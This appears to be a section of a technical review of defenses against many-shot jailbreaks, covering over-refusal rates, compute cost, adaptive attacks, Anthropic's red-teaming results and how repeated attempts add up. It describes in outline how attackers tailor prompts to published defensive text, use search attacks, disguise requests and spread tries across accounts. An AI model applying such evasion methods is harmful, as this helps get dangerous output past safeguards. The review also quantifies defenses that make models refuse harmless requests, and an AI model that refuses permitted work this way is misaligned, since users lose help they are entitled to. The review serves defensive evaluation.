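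The results in *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) are less reassuring. The study tested 11 defenses, including ICD, on six open models and found that most significantly reduced accuracy, particularly on the health and law questions in MMLU-Pro. The largest losses came from defenses other than ICD, such as one that breaks the text into unusual tokens. Still, Chen and colleagues used only the science, engineering and economics questions from MMLU-Pro, so they left out the subjects where the losses were most noticeable.

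### Refusals of harmless requests

A defense can make a model refuse requests it should answer, even if the model's test scores don't drop. Chen and colleagues measured this with XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, and OKTest, which covers more everyday ones. Each cell gives the share of harmless questions that the model refused or answered unhelpfully, first without SafeEnd and then with it.

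| Model | XSTest | OKTest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.0% → 9.2% | 8.0% → 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.3% → 19.7% | 1.6% → 3.2% |

Qwen's refusal rate on OKTest doubled from 1.6% to 3.2%, but in a test of 250 questions that is an increase from four refusals to eight, which could easily be chance. Fine-tuning on safety data with MUSE caused many more refusals, raising Llama's refusal rate on XSTest to 28.0%.

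Chen and colleagues didn't run these tests on ICD, but Zhang and colleagues measured its over-refusal using 200 harmless XSTest questions and 1,000 ordinary questions from real users. They concluded that defenses based on examples usually balance safety and usefulness better than strict filters or defenses that make the model scrutinize itself. One self-scrutiny defense made Gemma, Google's open model, refuse more than half of the harmless XSTest questions.

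In the same study, however, ICD had mixed results on plain harmful questions with no jailbreak. It lowered compliance on three models and raised it on the other three, with the largest increase on Mistral 7B, from 28% to 35%. A developer who adds refusals to every prompt may therefore see little benefit on prompts without a jailbreak.

The perplexity filter did worse, refusing a large share of ordinary user questions while reducing compliance with harmful questions by no more than 3.5 points on any model. The filter seemed to have almost no downside in Chen and colleagues' study, perhaps because the test questions there are tidy, while real users make typing errors and write in fragments. A different threshold could also explain the discrepancy.

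There's no over-refusal figure for CWD. Concern that safety instructions make models too defensive goes back at least to 2023, when Varshney and colleagues studied it in *The Art of Defending*. They found that asking a model to check its own safety made it refuse many harmless requests, while an instruction with both safe and unsafe examples did better. The closest later evidence on written warnings is Zheng and colleagues' finding, described earlier, that a safety prompt made models refuse more harmless questions. Zhang and colleagues found that refusal rates under self-reminders, which resemble CWD's opening paragraph, varied widely between models. Wang and colleagues also tested their safety instructions on XSTest, but they applied jailbreaks to the questions first, so a refusal isn't necessarily a mistake.

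Anthropic has measured how often classifiers cause refusals on real traffic. The first Constitutional Classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about one additional refusal per 260 queries. Cunningham and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 0.05% for the 2026 system, or one query in 2,000.

The false-refusal rate can be much higher for some users than the average over all traffic. If all the false refusals fell on the 1% of queries that concern chemistry or biology, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean wrongly refusing 5% of those queries. Both systems cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the moderation list above should pass. Covering ten more subjects, each with its own 0.05% of false refusals, could raise the overall rate by up to 0.5 percentage points.

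### Delay and computing cost

The added text slows responses only slightly. On Llama 3.1 8B, with a prompt containing 64 demonstrations, Chen and colleagues found that SafeEnd added about 0.05 seconds to each response and ICD's ten refusals added about 0.3 seconds. A perplexity filter added about 0.9 seconds because a model has to process the whole prompt an extra time. SafeEnd's text is the same length for any prompt, but the filter takes longer with each added example, so people who send the most examples wait longest. Nobody seems to have timed CWD, but its two warnings are short.

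Classifiers used to add significantly to the cost of running a model. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chips for running language models, puts the overhead at 23.7% for the first Constitutional Classifiers and roughly 1% for their successor.

The compute savings that Cunningham and colleagues report are consistent with this. Their exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the 2025 design, which would be an overhead of about 36%. Screening all traffic with a smaller classifier first, along with other efficiencies, cut compute by a factor of 5.4. Replacing the smaller classifier with the linear probe brought the total reduction to a factor of more than 40. Dividing 36% by 40 gives an overhead of 0.9%.

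These figures are averages over typical conversations. Sharma and colleagues estimated the first version's overhead from 1,000 exchanges sampled from Claude.ai, by counting the tokens each classifier would process and generate. A request with 500 examples and a one-word answer has far more input per word of output, so its overhead could be quite different.

According to *Exstill*, OpenAI sometimes reduces the wait by running its safety model alongside the main one, and it uses smaller, faster classifiers to decide what the safety model should examine. When the two models run at the same time, part of an answer may reach the user before the check finishes.

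### Learning from many examples is almost untested

None of the figures so far measure whether a person with 200 honest examples still gets good answers. Anil and colleagues left CWD's side effects to future work, and nobody seems to have measured them since. Wei and colleagues tested ICD on MT-Bench and on GLUE, a set of short language tasks such as judging whether one sentence implies another. Neither benchmark involves learning from a long list of examples. Wei and colleagues also added only one or two refusals, while Anil and colleagues used 20 against long attacks.

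Chen and colleagues' long-input tests come closer to measuring whether a defended model can still learn from examples, but they mostly consist of questions about long documents, and a model can find a fact in a document without learning a new rule. LongBench v2 includes some tasks that a model must learn from its input, but Chen and colleagues report only the overall score, which could easily hide a failure on those tasks.

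The best test so far is Ackerman and Panickssery's parity task, adapted from Agarwal and colleagues. Each example is a row of 16 ones and zeros followed by 16 labels, each indicating whether the number of ones up to that position is even or odd. For the row 1, 0, 1, 1, the labels would be odd, odd, even, odd. The prompt contains no instructions, so the model has to work out the rule from the examples. Ackerman and Panickssery used between 1 and 64 examples, and accuracy improved with more examples up to a point.

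Ackerman and Panickssery's fine-tuned model did essentially as well as the original on the parity task. This is good evidence that a model can resist harmful demonstrations and still learn from harmless ones. However, they had added some number-sequence tasks to the training data to preserve this ability, and parity involves nothing sensitive, so the result may not extend to very different tasks or to sensitive topics. They ran the test on the fine-tuned model, so it doesn't show how stripping speaker markers alone would affect learning from harmless examples.

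Another of their results is a reason not to rely on standard tests. The fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests than the original, and its MT-Bench score barely changed (7.73, compared with 7.85). But when two language models compared the final replies in long harmless conversations, they chose the original model's reply 52% to 59% of the time and the fine-tuned model's only 18% to 23%. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute this to the fine-tuned model's style, which had less explanation and fewer lists. This drawback appeared only in side-by-side comparisons of long conversations.

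Honest examples can also weaken a defense, as the harmless question-and-answer pairs sometimes did in Wang and colleagues' tests. A developer who needs both examples and a safety instruction should therefore test them together.

### An experiment that would measure the cost

A direct test would use two sorting tasks that differ only in content. The model would sort customer messages in one task, and abusive and ordinary comments for a moderation tool in the other. Both would use arbitrary codes such as A1 and B2, so the model could learn the scheme only from the examples.

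The researchers would run each task with 0, 4, 16, 64 and 256 examples under six conditions: no defense, ICD, SafeEnd, CWD, stripped speaker markers, and an input classifier. With 1,000 test messages for each of the 60 combinations, a model would answer 60,000 prompts, and an accuracy of 90% would have a margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points. Using the same messages in every condition would make the comparisons more precise.

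Each answer should count as correct, wrong or refused, and the main score should be the share of all messages that the model sorted correctly. If refusals were left out, a defense that made a model refuse every difficult message could appear to improve the model's accuracy. In *BioFirewall*, leaving refusals out instead of counting them as hazard warnings changed the measured share of toxins detected by a factor of about ten.

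The pattern of losses would help identify the cause. If a defense hurt both tasks equally, it would probably be interfering with learning or with the form of the answer. If it hurt only the moderation task, the model would be reacting to the content. A loss that grew with the number of examples would suggest that the defense was flattening the learning curve, which is the risk implied by the power law. A roughly constant loss would suggest that the added text was interrupting the answer.

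The same study should include many-shot attacks on the same models, so that developers can compare the harmful answers a defense prevents with the answers to honest requests that it spoils. It should also present the examples both as one long user message and as earlier turns of the conversation. Honest developers use both formats, and stripping markers from user text would affect only the first.

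## Do these defenses hold against attackers who adapt to them?

Nobody seems to have tested the Cautionary Warning Defense (CWD) or SafeEnd against attackers who designed their prompts to get past them. In-Context Defense (ICD) did much worse when an attack took its refusals into account. People have bypassed Anthropic's classifiers, though usually only after many hours of work.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

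A fixed test runs ready-made attacks against a model with and without a defense. This measures how well the defense stops people who copy known jailbreaks. An adaptive attacker learns how the defense works, sees which attempts fail, and changes the attack to get past it. Developers have to deploy a defense before anyone can attack it, so the attacker can always respond.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defenses with adaptive attacks and achieved an attack success rate (ASR) above 90% against most of them. Most of the papers that introduced these defenses had reported rates near zero.

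The 12 defenses didn't include ICD, CWD, SafeEnd or Constitutional Classifiers, but they did include some similar ones. Prompt sandwiching, for example, protects a model that reads outside material, such as emails, by repeating the user's request after that material. Like CWD and SafeEnd, it puts trusted text last. Its ASR was as low as 1% with fixed attacks and above 95% with adaptive ones. This shows that putting trusted text last isn't enough by itself, though CWD might do better because it warns about harm instead of repeating a task.

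The study also tested four input detectors. The attack success rate was above 90% against three of them and 71% against the fourth. In these tests, the attack program had access to each detector's confidence score, which a provider can withhold.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attacks plenty of computing power to test whether the defenses could fail. They didn't measure how much work each defense added for an attacker. A defense that fails such a test may still stop casual attackers, and the researchers consider detectors useful for this.

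### The adaptive test of refusal examples

In the preprint on ICD, Wei and colleagues also tested refusal examples against the two search attacks they had used on self-reminders. Both attacks use the model's internal calculations, one to find a suffix for the request and the other to find a prefix. The refusal examples stayed in the prompt during the search, so the attacks could look for text that worked despite them.

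| Attack | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Qwen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix search, no defense | 95% | 38% | 63% | 65% |
| Suffix search, two refusals | 75% | 20% | 24% | 40% |
| Prefix search, no defense | 91% | 54% | 55% | 67% |
| Prefix search, two refusals | 81% | 27% | 23% | 44% |

Two refusals stopped 39% of the suffix attacks that would otherwise have worked. Against suffixes copied from other models, they lowered the average ASR on the same three models from 39% to 8%, a 78% reduction. Some of this difference may come from fitting the suffix to the model rather than to the defense. Separating the two effects would have required searching for suffixes on each undefended model and then adding the refusals.

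Wei and colleagues also ran a fairly short search of 100 steps, while Nasr and colleagues give 500 as the usual number for the suffix attack. A longer search might have raised the attack success rate both with and without the refusals.

The two teams disagree about whether this test was adaptive. Wei and colleagues call it "fully adaptive" because the refusals were present during the search. Nasr and colleagues cite it as an example of researchers running a general-purpose attack without redesigning it for the defense. Both descriptions are fair, and either way the test probably understates what a determined attacker could do.

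The attacks require access to the model's weights, and an attacker with the weights can run the model without ICD. The results matter more when a developer builds a product on an open model, because an attacker can then develop attacks on a private copy. Neither attack included harmful demonstrations, so the test doesn't show how well ICD would work against an adaptive many-shot attack.

### What the tests of CWD and SafeEnd left out

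Anil and colleagues tested CWD on many-shot prompts of 8 to 205 demonstrations. They don't report changing any of these prompts to counter the warnings, so the drop from 61% to 2% on Claude 2.0 is a result against a fixed attack.

Chen and colleagues tested SafeEnd against Crescendo and X-teaming, two attacks that adapt to the model's replies during a conversation. They don't describe redesigning either attack to get past SafeEnd, and they leave "more adaptive adversaries" to future work.

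Both papers print their complete defensive text, so an attacker can tailor a prompt to the text that will follow it. Neither paper measured how much this would help.

### What red-teamers found about Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's classifiers have had much more adversarial testing. Before February 2025, Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype of Constitutional Classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten of the test's forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking it, and none found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

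Anthropic then opened a more practical version to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it in total. Four of them got through all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak. All four succeeded in the last two days, so a five-day test would have missed them.

Cunningham and colleagues later compared four versions of the system. They counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever an attack got the system to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

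| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Final system, with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 |

The final system's rate is the lowest, but it is based on a single vulnerability. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. This is only a rough check, because attempts by the same person aren't independent, and the questions and rewards changed between tests.

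Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that nobody had found one by its publication. The third system gives reason for caution, because experts outside its reward program found a universal jailbreak with substantial effort and automated tools, although no participant in the program did.

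Disguising a request to get past the classifiers can also make the answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues applied two successful disguises to a set of difficult science questions, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. An attacker who gets an answer may get a wrong one. But the gap between the two disguises suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

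### How repeated tries add up

Suppose an attack has a 2% chance of working each time, which was the ASR with CWD on Claude 2.0. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 works is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

If tries are independent and each has a 2% chance of success, an attacker has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 35 tries. At SafeEnd's attack success rate of about 4%, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries would be 98%. Even at a rate of 0.1%, it would be nearly 10%.

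Tries are often not independent, though. An ASR is an average over many requests, and the same average can hide very different risks:

| How a 2% ASR could arise | Requests that get a harmful answer within 100 tries |
|---|---|
| Every request has a 2% chance per try | 87% |
| Half have a 4% chance, and the rest have none | 49% |
| 2% always work, and the rest never do | 2% |

To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to try each request many times and report each request's results separately. If the model is set to answer without randomness, repeating a prompt should produce the same answer, so only a changed prompt counts as a new try.

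Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. Attackers can learn from failures what to change, and a method that works once may work on other requests. The single vulnerability in the final Anthropic system took 30 hours to find, but using it then got answers to more than five of the eight questions. The rate of 0.005 per 1,000 attempts therefore measures how hard it was to find a working method, and putting it into the formula above would badly understate the risk once someone has found one.

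The attacker also has to recognize a successful answer. In the public test, an automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have to follow the answer's instructions to find out, which is slower and harder. This matters less when the attacker wants something easy to judge, such as an insult.

### How a defender can respond to persistent attackers

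Output checks and retraining have some experimental support. Account limits and monitoring have good arguments behind them but no published test against many-shot attacks.

In the 2% example, limiting an attacker to 10 tries would lower the chance of success from 87% to 18%. But an attacker with ten accounts would still have 100 tries.

Monitoring can be more selective because it counts suspicious requests instead of all requests. Suppose a monitor notices half of the failed attacks and never notices a successful one, and the provider closes an account after five detections. On each try, the attack succeeds with probability 2% and fails detectably with probability 49%. When one of these two things happens, it is a success 2/51 of the time, or about 3.9%. The chance of succeeding before the fifth detection is therefore

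1 − (1 − 0.039)^5 ≈ 18%

So an unreliable monitor can still be useful against someone who needs many tries. But the provider can't just close accounts after a fixed number of flags, because at the 0.05% refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured, an honest customer who sent 10,000 requests would collect about five. The limit would have to depend on how often flags occur, and preferably a person would review the account before the provider closes it. A business that serves thousands of people through one API account is a harder case, since closing the account would cut off all of them.

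Anthropic suggests investigating users who repeatedly trigger its classifiers and updating the classifiers when someone finds a weakness. It did neither during the public test, so the results don't show how much these measures would help.

Developers could also keep the defensive text secret or vary it, for example by writing a new warning instead of copying CWD's, or by choosing at random from several refusals. Nobody seems to have tested this for CWD or SafeEnd, and the closest evidence is discouraging. One defense that Nasr and colleagues tested relied on a hidden prompt. The ASR was 76% when the attack program had no information about the defense and 95% when it had full information, so secrecy helped, but most attacks still worked.

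Checking the output has an advantage over changing the prompt, because a successful attack must produce a harmful answer however the attacker words the request. Attackers can disguise that answer, but the exchange classifier judges it alongside the prompt. This classifier had less than half the vulnerability rate of separate input and output classifiers, though the comparison is uncertain because there were only two vulnerabilities.

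Combining defenses should also help. If a warning lets through 2% of attacks and an output check misses 5% of the resulting harmful answers, together they would let through 0.1% if they fail independently. An adaptive attacker will look for prompts that get past both, so the real figure could be much higher. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked against several detectors combined.

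Retraining a guard on observed attacks, as Peng and colleagues did, can quickly close a known gap. But their tests didn't include attackers who studied the retrained guard, so the results don't show how quickly attackers would find a new gap.

### Why the trend matters more than one success rate

An attacker can choose how many demonstrations to use, so an ASR that is low at one length may not be low at others. The table uses the power law from the first section to compare a defense that doubles C with one that halves α, starting from an undefended model with C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0. It shows the probability of a one-word harmful answer.

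| Harmful demonstrations | No defense | C doubled | α halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14% | 2% | 2% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% | 14% |
| 4,096 | 88% | 78% | 37% |

The defenses look identical at 16 demonstrations, but the one that halves α holds up much better in longer attacks.

ICD's results on Vicuna show the same danger, because a test with only one harmful demonstration would have made ICD look nearly perfect. In the preprint, two refusal demonstrations lowered the ASR from 8% to 1% against one harmful demonstration, from 45% to 36% against five, and from 87% to 56% against ten.

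CWD and SafeEnd did better, keeping the ASR low at every length tested. SafeEnd also kept it below 2.1% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and below 2.5% on DeepSeek-V3, both larger models. But neither study published the negative log-likelihood (NLL) for the defended models, so the defenses could have weakened gradually without anyone noticing.

The attacks in SafeEnd's tests also seem to have been short for their number of demonstrations. Chen and colleagues list average prompt lengths of about 1,600 to 5,300 tokens. Prompts for GPT-4o averaged 2,649 tokens, about 2% of the 128,000 it accepts. The longest attacks on Claude 2.0 reached about 70,000 tokens, so SafeEnd's flat trend is weak evidence about prompts that long.

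Attackers can also combine many-shot jailbreaking with other jailbreaks. In Anil and colleagues' HarmBench tests on Claude 2.0, combining them raised the ASR at 128 demonstrations from 31% to around 40%. The flat trends for CWD and SafeEnd come from tests without such combinations.

### What a convincing adaptive test would include

A good test of CWD or SafeEnd would start with the fixed many-shot attack, so that the results can be compared with earlier work. Attackers would then try to break the defended model, with access to the full defensive text and enough time to revise their approach. They should also attack the undefended model with the same budget. Otherwise, a high ASR might only mean that they were better attackers than those in earlier studies.

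Tests of these defenses should include both human attackers and automated search programs. In one comparison by Nasr and colleagues, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues also recommend that researchers try to break their own defenses by hand and make it easy for others to try.

Researchers should test many-shot attacks with prompts ranging from a few demonstrations to as many as the model accepts, both alone and combined with other jailbreaks. They should report the attack success rate at every length, the negative log-likelihood where the model's probabilities are available, and how success grows with the number of tries. They should also hold out some requests to test whether a successful method works on new ones.

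An automated search can find text that makes the judge count a harmless answer as a successful attack, so people should check the answers counted as successful. Nasr and colleagues checked theirs by hand for this reason.

Even if 300 independent attack attempts all failed, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 1% per attempt, which is enough for a persistent attacker. Researchers should report how much effort the attackers spent as well as whether they succeeded. They should also include the previous section's test on honest examples, since a defense that refuses every long prompt would pass all the attack tests.
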